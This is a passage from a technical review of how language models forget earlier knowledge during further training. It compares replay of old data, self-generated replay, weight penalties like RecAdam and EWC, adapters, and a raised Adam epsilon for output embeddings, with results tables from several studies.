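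Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) trained for even longer in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. They trained four Llama-type models, with 99 million to 6 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each of English, French and German, in that order. A longer version added Arabic and Japanese. The batches contained 0%, 25% or 50% text from the earlier languages. They found that replay made learning more stable and prevented forgetting.

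Abbes and colleagues also compared replay with using the extra compute to train a larger model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A 25% share of old data adds a third to the tokens, so it takes about as much compute as making the model a third larger, while a 50% share takes as much as doubling the model's size. They found that the 25% share was a better use of compute than a larger model, but that going up to 50% was not. This comparison covers only training. A larger model also needs more compute every time someone uses it, while replay adds compute only during training, so heavy use would favour more replay.

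These results are compatible with the 1% rule, because Bethune and colleagues used at most 30 million new tokens, while these runs used billions. But neither of the two larger studies tried a replay share between zero and 10%, so we don't know how little replay would be enough for a long run.

### Aligning the gradients

Abbes and colleagues also tested gradient alignment, which tries to make each step on new text help with the old text too. Their method builds on the one by Riemer and colleagues that favours aligned gradients. Training proceeds normally on mixed batches, but every 500 batches the program pulls the weights back towards where they were 500 batches earlier:

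$$w \leftarrow w_{\text{earlier}} + \epsilon\,(w - w_{\text{earlier}})$$

In this simplified form of the rule, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, a weight that has moved from 1.0 to 1.5 goes back to 1.05.

It isn't obvious why this should align anything. The argument comes from earlier work on the procedure, called Reptile. For a small learning rate $\eta$, training on batches $B_1, \ldots, B_k$ and then pulling back approximately minimises

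$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[L(B_i) - \eta\sum_{j<i}\nabla L(B_i)\cdot\nabla L(B_j)\Big]$$

The second term is the dot product that measures transfer between two batches, so subtracting it favours weights where a step on French text also improves the model's English.

The pull-back adds almost no overhead to training, and Abbes and colleagues report that combining it with replay improves on replay alone. It also keeps the weights closer to their earlier values, which could reduce forgetting even if the gradients were no better aligned.

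### When replay helps with the new task

Kotha and Liang found that replay made their small models better at the new task, even though it took up part of the training. Whenever they added old web text to the second stage, they shortened the first stage to match, so the models with replay didn't train for longer in total.

They report the gains as data efficiency. A figure of 2 means that training without replay would have needed twice as much new data to reach the same loss. The first column below uses separate learning-rate schedules for the two stages, and the other two use the single schedule, each compared with the same schedule without replay:

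| New data | Replay, separate schedules | Replay, single schedule | Replay and earlier exposure, single schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

They suggest two reasons. Training is unstable for a few steps when the data changes suddenly, and replay slightly reduces this instability. A model trained only on a small dataset also tends to overfit it. Bethune and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned models on 900,000 tokens of company emails. The loss on unseen emails fell when they added a little replay and rose again when they added more.

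The last column shows the limits of replay when some of the new data could also be included in the first stage. Measured on a logarithmic scale, replay alone achieved only 46% of the best possible gain for instructions and 67% for mathematics, so it did not fully replace early exposure for either, though it did for code. When the team moved three quarters of the code into the first stage, replay stopped helping, presumably because the change to the second stage was less abrupt.

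Most developers can't change how a model was pretrained, but they can add replay when they train it further. Kotha and Liang tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. Replaying general instruction data improved its accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5%, and replaying general web text improved its accuracy on questions in Basque by up to 2%. Replay did lengthen training here. The results are evidence that replay need not hurt performance on the new task, but not that these shares of replay data prevent forgetting, because none of these experiments measured it.

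### Which examples to replay

Replay normally draws old text at random, which wastes training on text the model still predicts well. Jin and Ren found that models tend to forget the same documents whatever they are learning, so replaying those documents should be more efficient.

*When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from flashcard software. Its Spaced Repetition Training schedules a review for each example and converts the model's prediction error at that review into a grade from 0 to 5. After good grades, the gaps between reviews grow, for example from 1 training step to 6, 15, 38 and 95. A grade below 3 resets the gap to 1 step.

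They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a replay share of 20%. The scores below are accuracy in percent on academic knowledge (MMLU), mixed reasoning (BBH) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

| Training | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 57.5 | 53.9 | 77.6 |
| No replay | 51.4 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| Random replay | 50.0 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Scheduled replay | 57.8 | 52.6 | 76.7 |

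Scheduled replay preserved nearly everything, while random replay did far more damage than no replay. This is weak evidence against ordinary replay in general, because each row comes from a single training run and the other experiments in this section show nothing like it. The replayed text was also the wrong kind for protecting mathematics, since it was older Wikipedia articles and code, and the model had learned to work through problems partly from instruction data. Its MMLU score fell by only 7.5 points, so it may have lost the ability to write out an answer in the expected form rather than most of its knowledge.

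Atreya and colleagues' test of different replay shares gives another reason for caution. With scheduled replay at a 20% share, a smaller model, TinyLlama, reached 49.6% accuracy on questions about old Wikipedia articles. At the six other shares they tried, from 5% to 95%, accuracy was between 20.6% and 27.4%. It is hard to see why a sound method would work at 20% but fail at both 5% and 35%. They have not released their code or test questions, so others can't easily check the result.

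### Letting old and new text compete

Replay on Demand, the method that Thede and colleagues propose, chooses which passages to train on and what share of them are old. At each step, it collects twice as many passages as it needs, half of them old and half new. An old passage's score is how much its loss has risen since training began. A new passage's score is the gap between its current loss and its loss under a specialist model, a copy already trained on the new text alone. The model then trains on the passages with the highest scores.

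Suppose an old passage's loss has risen from 1.8 before training to 2.1 now, while a new passage has a loss of 2.4 and the specialist achieves 2.2 on it. The old passage scores 0.3 (2.1 − 1.8) and the new one 0.2 (2.4 − 2.2), so the old passage comes first. At the start of training, all the old passages score zero and the model trains almost entirely on new text. Replay increases as the model forgets, and it reached 19–32% towards the end of the runs.

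On legal text, the method used 21% replay on average. The old-text loss rose by 0.071 and test accuracy fell by 4.9 points, compared with 0.082 and 5.5 points for a fixed share of 20%. This improvement is small and comes from a single run. On German text, the model retained as much as it did with a fixed 32% share and learned German slightly better. The method also allocated replay better. It replayed the old material that the model forgot most without replay up to 2.1 times as often as random sampling would have, and replayed mathematics textbooks, which the model remembered well, less often.

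The method uses more compute than the number of training tokens suggests. Scoring a passage takes about a third as much compute as training on it, and the method scores two passages for every one it uses, which adds roughly two thirds of an ordinary run. Training the specialist takes another full run, bringing the total to about 2.7 times the compute of an ordinary run. With only twice the compute, Thede and colleagues could train on 24 billion tokens with a fixed 50% share of old data, and that model forgot slightly less on legal text, though it also learned a little less.

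A smaller model can largely replace a larger one for choosing training passages. Thede and colleagues recorded the passages chosen for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and trained one with 35 billion on the same sequence. The larger model's loss on old text rose by 0.024, compared with 0.027 for a fixed 32% share of old data, but its test accuracy fell by 5.0 points instead of 4.4. A fixed share of 20% to 30% comes close to matching the method, so the method's main advantage is that a developer doesn't have to try several shares to find a good one.

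### Stand-in corpora

Replay is hardest to arrange for models whose developers keep the pretraining data private, as Qwen's do. Thede and colleagues used Nemotron's corpus as a stand-in when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on German:

| Replay from the stand-in | Rise in loss on the stand-in | Fall on tests, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| 17%, random | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| 32%, random | 0.019 | 3.9 |
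| On demand, 16% on average | 0.028 | 6.1 |

Random replay at 17% halved the fall in test accuracy, even with another model's data. Loss rose less with Replay on Demand than with 17% random replay, but Replay on Demand did worse than random replay on the tests. The gap was largest in reasoning and mathematics, where accuracy fell by about 10 points without replay, 6 with Replay on Demand, and less than that with random replay at either fixed share.

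The likely cause is that loss on a stand-in is a poor signal of forgetting. Nemotron had already learned its own corpus, so a change in loss there mostly reflected forgetting. Qwen had not learned that corpus and could still improve on it. Suppose forgetting raises Qwen's loss on a mathematics passage by 0.05, while adapting to the stand-in's style lowers it by 0.05. The passage then scores zero, so the program doesn't replay it, even though Qwen has become worse at mathematics. Random replay includes mathematics regardless of score. No run used Qwen's real data, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from the stand-in.

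Marek and colleagues, by contrast, found that replaying substitute data was worse than no replay, possibly because their new training did less damage, so learning an unfamiliar corpus hurt more than the replay helped. Matching the old model's outputs avoids that harm. Thede and colleagues point this out but didn't try it, since it requires storing or recomputing the old model's predictions for every token.

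### When replay can be left out

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, left out replay on purpose in order to compare ways of teaching a model the contents of a few hundred documents. Another language model, or the model itself, rewrites each document many times, for example as a case study or a teacher's explanation, and the model then trains on the results. They checked two of the trained models for forgetting:

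| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After 11 million tokens | Llama-3-8B, before | After 455 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.9 | 70.5 | 62.3 | 56.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.4 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 48.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 47.2 | 45.6 | 44.8 | 44.2 |
| WinoGrande | 73.3 | 73.2 | 73.0 | 68.2 |
| Average | 61.0 | 61.1 | 58.6 | 54.3 |

After 11 million tokens, the average had not fallen, and MMLU had lost about 3% of its margin over guessing. After 455 million tokens, it had lost about 17%. Two other ways of rewriting the same documents led to similar falls in the longer training run, so the style of the new text probably wasn't the cause.

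The amount of training is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the two runs also used different models and documents. Qwen wrote its own training text, which was probably close to what it would have predicted, while Llama's came from a different model. Tang and colleagues didn't repeat either run with replay, so we don't know how much of Llama's loss replay would have prevented.

Whether a loss of 4 points matters depends on the purpose of the training. Llama's accuracy on questions about the new documents rose from 39% to 57%. A company that wants a model only to answer questions about its own manuals might accept the loss, while one that releases a general assistant probably would not.

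A developer can leave out replay with little forgetting if the new training covers a few million tokens at a low learning rate, especially if the text resembles the pretraining data. In Bethune and colleagues' Wikipedia figures, for example, 1% replay would have reduced the rise in loss only from about 0.09 to 0.07. With billions of new tokens, leaving out replay causes substantial forgetting. Nemotron's score on general tests fell 12.2 points after legal training without replay, and 10% replay would have prevented almost half of that drop without making the model any worse at legal text.

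In the short runs, a 1% share of replay adds only 1% to the training, so compute is rarely a good reason to leave it out. A better reason is a lack of suitable old text. In that case, it makes sense to test the model on general tasks before and after a short trial run, and to look for a substitute, such as text generated by the model, only if the scores fall.

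## Protection without the original data

Many developers have a pretrained model but not the text it was trained on. They can still generate replay text from the model, or limit how far the new training moves the weights from their original values.

### Replay text from the model itself

Pretraining teaches a next-token model the distribution of its training text, so samples from the model can stand in for that text. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before the new training and sample documents from it, given only a start-of-text token. They store no old examples and write no prompts. They then add a replay loss on these samples to the new training.

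On such samples, ordinary next-token prediction and output matching have the same goal:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[-\log p_{\text{new}}(x)\big] = \text{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}) + H(p_{\text{old}})$$

The left side is the average prediction loss on text from the old model. The last term, the entropy of the old model, doesn't depend on the new weights, so lowering the prediction loss also lowers the divergence. If the old model gives "longer" a probability of 60% in some context, about 60% of its samples continue with "longer", and the loss is lowest when the new model also gives it 60%. But each sample provides only one word as the target, which makes the gradients noisy, whereas output matching uses all the probabilities at once.

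In the simplest test, Marek and colleagues taught a model with 2 million parameters four tasks on three-digit numbers, one after another: addition, reversing the digits, sorting them, and addition modulo 1,000. Accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but self-generated replay prevented any forgetting. This is close to a best case, because the generated samples looked exactly like the original problems.

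They then pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Matching outputs on self-generated text prevented forgetting about as well as matching them on the real pretraining text, and the ordinary loss did only slightly worse. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, learned less mathematics and forgot more.

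A chat model is harder to sample from because its later training teaches it to answer users rather than write documents. But Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct still produced text like its pretraining data when Marek and colleagues gave it only the opening marker. The first three samples began as a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. In the Verilog experiment, output matching on such samples almost eliminated forgetting, as it did on the substitute corpus.

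Self-generated text also contains the model's errors. This may be why it protected fewer facts than real replay in the experiments with invented biographies. Even the better model in those experiments could give only 83% of the old answers in full before the second round. Wang and colleagues propose a more targeted method, STOC, which takes the phrases in the new text that contribute most to the model's attention and has the old model continue them. If a new biography mentions a John, for example, the old model may write about other people called John. The replay then covers tokens that old and new facts share, where their theory predicts interference. They report that STOC reduces forgetting on both invented and real data.

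### Spare capacity and the learning rate

Self-generated replay can't help a model that has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. By that estimate, a model with 6 million parameters can store at most about 3 megabytes, regardless of how much text it is trained on.

They pretrained models of this size on English and Spanish text, one on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, and then trained both further on Spanish with output matching. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the heavily trained one could improve only by losing some of its English. When they made the matching loss stronger, small or heavily trained models forgot less but failed to reach the target Spanish loss within 100 passes through the data.

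This matters in practice because developers who want models that are cheap to run often train small ones for a very long time, some on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. In these experiments, though, model size mattered less than replay. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, but adding output matching reduced forgetting far more than the extra size did.

If the model has enough capacity, replay reduces the number of training steps needed. A low learning rate also reduces forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubles the steps needed to reach the same loss on the new text, and below a certain point, lowering it further no longer reduces forgetting. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high rate with little forgetting. Their replay batches were usually a quarter of the size of the new ones. Training on those batches and running the frozen copy would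 add roughly a third to the compute, not counting the compute needed to generate the text.

Most of these models had 46 million parameters or fewer, and only the Verilog experiment used one with a billion. Nearly all the experiments also added just one new task, so errors had little chance to build up over repeated rounds of self-generated replay.

### A 120-billion-parameter case

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes the method's use at a much larger scale. Locai Labs adapted Nemotron 3 Super, an open Nvidia model, to the Welsh language, British culture and computer terminal tasks. Three of the nine training datasets were replay data. The original model generated two of them by answering chat prompts and producing reasoning traces, and the third came from Nvidia's post-training data.

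The replay sets together made up 22% of the examples, but the model had generated fewer than half of the replay examples. Jupiter-N is therefore a case of mixed replay. Drayson also used LoRA and a low learning rate, both of which limit how much training can change the model.

The model learned the new skills and kept the old ones that Drayson tested. It completed 52.7% of the terminal tasks, up from 43.6%, and its score on a Welsh version of MMLU rose from 56.0% to 61.3%. It scored 94.0% on school mathematics, compared with 93.6% before. There was no 120-billion-parameter run without replay, so replay may not be the reason the mathematics score held.

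Trial runs on a 4-billion-parameter version do include such a comparison:

| Training | Instruction following | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| New data, no synthetic replay | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| New data and synthetic replay | 88.2 | 81.1 |

Synthetic replay recovered 2.1 of the 2.6 points lost on instruction following and none of the loss on mathematics. The replay prompts were for chat and instruction following, so replay may protect mainly what the samples contain. But Drayson changed other training settings between runs, and mathematics scores didn't fall in separate trials with reasoning switched off.

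### A penalty in place of the old loss

RecAdam, the optimizer that Chen and colleagues propose in *Recall and Learn*, needs neither old text nor generated text. It replaces the missing old loss with a penalty on moving the weights. The derivation assumes that pretraining ended at a minimum of the old loss, $w^{\text{old}}$, so that only the curvature matters nearby. EWC approximates this curvature with one importance value per weight, but estimating those values normally takes some of the old data. Chen and colleagues therefore give every weight the same importance:

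$$L_{\text{old}}(w) \approx \text{constant} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i (w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Penalizing changes to all weights equally can limit new learning. In the earlier two-weight example, the old loss was $2x^2$ and the new loss was $\tfrac{1}{2}(x+y-1)^2$, so changing only $y$ could minimize both. The uniform penalty also restricts $y$, although the old loss doesn't depend on it. With $\gamma = 1$, training stops at $x = y = 1/3$, where the old loss is 0.22 and the new loss is 0.06. Replay, or EWC with the correct importance values, would bring both losses to zero.

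RecAdam limits this cost by phasing the penalty out during training:

$$L = \lambda(t)\,L_{\text{new}} + \big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\,\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i (w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

With $k = 0.1$ and $t_0 = 250$, the new task has a weight of 0.7% at step 200, 50% at step 250 and 99.3% at step 300. A smaller $k$ makes the change more gradual. This keeps the model's weights closer to their old values but slows learning, so the model may not finish learning the new task.

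Chen and colleagues wanted to improve fine-tuned models, and they raised BERT-base's average on eight GLUE tasks from 83.2 to 84.3, mostly through gains on the four tasks with fewer than 10,000 examples. They could start from random weights because the penalty pulls these towards the pretrained values in the first steps, and this worked slightly better than starting from the pretrained weights.

These results provide little evidence about retention because the only measure of forgetting was the distance between the old and new weights, which the two-weight example showed to be a poor guide. The penalty has also almost vanished by the end of training, so a long run could move the weights away again.

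### When a masked-word loss destroys an encoder

EWC itself did well in a case that also bears on the argument from format. Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2022), in *Overcoming Barriers to Skill Injection in Language Modeling*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on about 22,000 additions and subtractions. They used a masked-word loss in which the model had to predict the result. After 50 passes through the data, they fine-tuned it on five GLUE tasks:

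| Task | Original | After arithmetic | After arithmetic with EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.86 |

Without EWC, the model scored at chance on grammar and near chance on MNLI, which has three labels. Even training on MNLI's more than 390,000 examples didn't repair the damage. So keeping the masked-word format doesn't protect the model when the text and the answers are this narrow.

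EWC prevented most of the damage without reducing the improvement in arithmetic, where the typical error fell from about 34 to 1.6 with or without it. However, Sharma and colleagues tried a wide range of penalty strengths, and the stronger ones stopped the model from learning arithmetic.

These scores were measured after fine-tuning, as in Arumae and colleagues' medical experiments. They are consistent with EWC's failure to preserve facts about the invented people, because a penalty could keep an encoder useful as a starting point for fine-tuning without preserving individual facts.

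### Freezing the old weights

A developer can also freeze the old weights and train new ones, instead of penalising changes to the old ones. An adapter is a small trainable module inserted into a frozen network. *K-Adapter* (2020) adds separate adapters to RoBERTa, one trained to classify relations between entities and another to predict grammatical relations between words. Removing the adapters restores the original model exactly, but while they are in place they change the model's outputs, so it can still do worse on old tasks.

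*Learning Multi-Step Reasoning by Solving Arithmetic Tasks* (Wang and Lu, 2023) used adapters because work on GenBERT had shown that arithmetic training can damage an encoder's language skills. Its dataset, MsAT, contains 85,000 generated problems such as "A=1. C=3. A+B=C. B?", and the model must write the solution steps as short lines of code. Wang and Lu froze RoBERTa-base and trained adapters in each of its layers, together with a decoder that writes the answer. Each adapter compresses a layer's output from 768 numbers to 64 and expands it again. This takes about 98,000 weights, compared with roughly 7 million in the layer itself.

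After this stage, they fine-tuned the adapters and RoBERTa together on maths problems written in ordinary English. Accuracy on SVAMP, the hardest set, was 39.8%, up from 30.3% for the earlier model they built on. Training all the weights on MsAT taught the arithmetic about as well as training only the adapters, but led to lower scores on every set of English problems.

So adapters hardly reduced new learning here, if at all, and they probably protected the language skills that the English problems require. The evidence for this protection is indirect, since Wang and Lu didn't test any old task. They also didn't try full training with a retained MLM loss, which was GenBERT's remedy.

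Direct evidence on old facts comes from T5. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, continued training a 737-million-parameter version on 168 million tokens of recent news. They used fill-in-the-blank tests to probe facts that should stay the same, facts that had changed, and facts that were new. Their summary measure is

$$\text{FUAR} = \frac{\text{loss on unchanged facts}}{\text{gain on changed facts} + \text{gain on new facts}}$$

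A model scores 0.5 if it loses 4 points on unchanged facts while gaining 3 on changed facts and 5 on new ones, and lower scores are better.

Jang and colleagues compared RecAdam, replay, and methods that add parameters, including LoRA and a version of K-Adapter. Adding parameters worked best in most of their experiments but required extra memory. They also identified repeated passes through the same news as a critical cause of forgetting.

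Their test shows that replay can preserve outdated facts, a problem that general benchmarks miss. If the old text lists Cristiano Ronaldo as a Juventus player and the new text lists him as a Manchester United player, replay also trains the model on the outdated answer. Self-generated replay and output matching have the same problem, since they preserve the old model's outdated answers along with its correct ones.

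### Words the new text never uses

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces some of the forgetting to one part of the network. The paper studies next-token models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, mostly by training them further on Korean and measuring how much their loss on English text and code rises.

The last layer of a language model holds an output embedding for every token, a vector $w_t$. The model scores each token by multiplying this vector with a vector $h$ that represents the context, then turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss for token $t$ is

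$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \begin{cases} (p_t - 1)\,h & \text{if } t \text{ is the correct token} \\ p_t\,h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A correct token's vector moves towards the context, and every other vector moves away from it. In Korean text, the token for an English word is almost never correct, so its vector moves away at nearly every position. These movements are tiny because the model gives the token a very low probability, but they point in similar directions.

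Adam, the usual optimizer, makes them large. Leaving out weight decay, its step for each weight is

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\hat{m}$ is a running average of the gradient and $\hat{v}$ a running average of its square. If the gradient keeps the same sign, $\hat{m}$ and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ are about the same size, so their ratio is close to 1 even when the gradient is minute. The constant $\epsilon$ would shrink such steps, but at its default of $10^{-8}$ it is too small to do so.

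Han and colleagues address this by raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings alone. If $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ is $5 \times 10^{-8}$, a typical value there, this reduces a weight's update from 83% of a full step under the default setting to 0.05%. Tokens that appear often in the new text have larger gradients, so their vectors can still change.

The table shows the rise in loss on old text after 40 million tokens of Korean:

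| Model | Default $\epsilon$ | Higher $\epsilon$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.66 | 0.37 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.20 | 68% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.36 | 0.19 | 48% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.14 | 0.69 | 39% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 65% |

Across the seven models that trained stably, the change removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting without measurably reducing how well they learned Korean, and it adds no compute. The remaining forgetting can still be serious. OLMo's loss rise of 0.69 means that it gives the correct token in the old data about half its former probability, on a geometric average. Results also varied between runs. Two of six Pythia-410M runs recovered little and learned less Korean.

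The paper's claim that forgetting "lives" in the output embeddings is too strong. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models, but freezing a group of weights with larger gradients in the main layers removed 25% to 57%. Freezing the main-layer weights usually also reduced learning, by up to 41%, while freezing those output weights did not. The results support the narrower claim that freezing part of the output embeddings reduces forgetting with almost no loss of learning.

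The timing of the correction also matters. Han and colleagues tried removing the drift from the vectors after training, and recovered less than 5% of the loss. The output embeddings had apparently changed in ways that compensated for the drift, so they no longer fitted once it was removed. In one test, moving all the weights halfway back to their original values undid 81% of the forgetting, but also 30% of the new learning.

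The remedy also depends on the new text. Before training, a developer can count how many tokens in a sample of old text rarely occur in the new corpus. With Pythia's vocabulary, these tokens made up 63% of the sample when the new corpus was Korean, 56% when it was computer code and 34% when it was mathematics. Forgetting was also greatest for Korean and least for mathematics, although the Korean runs used a higher learning rate. When the new data was English instructions, raising $\epsilon$ removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting.

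Replay still adds something. The next table shows how much of the forgetting each measure removed when training on Korean:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-0.5B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% replay | 28% | 38% |
| Higher $\epsilon$ | 70% | 43% |
| Both | 80% | 74% |

If the two worked independently, the expected totals would be 78% and 65%. The higher $\epsilon$ is therefore useful alongside replay, and can partly replace it when the original text is missing.

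### What protection costs in new learning

Han and colleagues also ran several other methods on the same model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with the same 40 million tokens of Korean and no replay. Both columns are relative to ordinary training:

| Method | Forgetting removed | Change in new learning |
|---|---|---|
| Higher $\epsilon$ for output embeddings | 70% | +0.4% |
| Uniform weight penalty, moderate | 29% | −4% |
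| Uniform weight penalty, strong | 64% | −15% |
| LoRA | 12% | −27% |
| Lowest six layers frozen | −3% | −11% |
| Very low learning rate | 99% | −54% |
| Matching the old model's outputs | 96% | −95% |

The uniform penalty is the same as RecAdam's, except that it isn't phased out, and its drawback is consistent with the two-weight example. Freezing the lowest layers made forgetting slightly worse, so we can't assume that freezing layers protected APOLLO. But 22 of APOLLO's 24 layers were frozen, which left far less of the model free to change.

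LoRA also did poorly in Marek and colleagues' study, but it was among the better methods in Jang and colleagues'. The models, texts and measures all differ between the studies. Whether the output embeddings are trained may matter. LoRA normally leaves them frozen, and when Han and colleagues trained them at LoRA's high learning rate, forgetting rose 23-fold. Raising $\epsilon$ removed 91% of that.

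The last row seems to contradict Marek and colleagues, who found that output matching prevents forgetting without blocking new learning. The results probably differ because the two groups matched the old model's predictions on different kinds of text. Marek and colleagues used text resembling the old data. Han and colleagues had no old text, so they used the Korean data, where training is supposed to change the predictions. They didn't test self-generated replay, so we don't know how it compares with the higher $\epsilon$ on the same model.

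### Words that selective masking never hides

Selective masking might cause a similar drift in an encoder, though this is an inference from the gradient formula, since Han and colleagues studied only next-token models. In APOLLO's training, a word used only as a noun, such as "temperature", is never the correct answer. The loss would therefore push the word's output embedding away from the context at every masked position, however often the word appears in the surrounding text.

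Two facts suggest a weaker effect than in the Korean experiments. First, RoBERTa uses the same vector for a word as input and as output, so the vector for "temperature" also receives gradients whenever the word appears as context, and these may counteract the drift. Second, APOLLO trained only the top two layers. If the word vectors were also frozen, they couldn't drift, and only the trained layers could lower the scores of nouns.

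One could test this by training all of RoBERTa's weights with selective masking, once with the default $\epsilon$ and once with the higher one, and comparing the masked-word loss on nouns. If the loss rose less with the higher $\epsilon$, drift would be part of the cause.

Output matching is another possible remedy that needs no old data. A frozen copy of RoBERTa could predict hidden nouns in the new sentences, and the model in training could learn to match those predictions. This should interfere less with new learning than the matching in the Korean experiment, because selective masking isn't meant to teach the model anything new about which nouns fill a gap.
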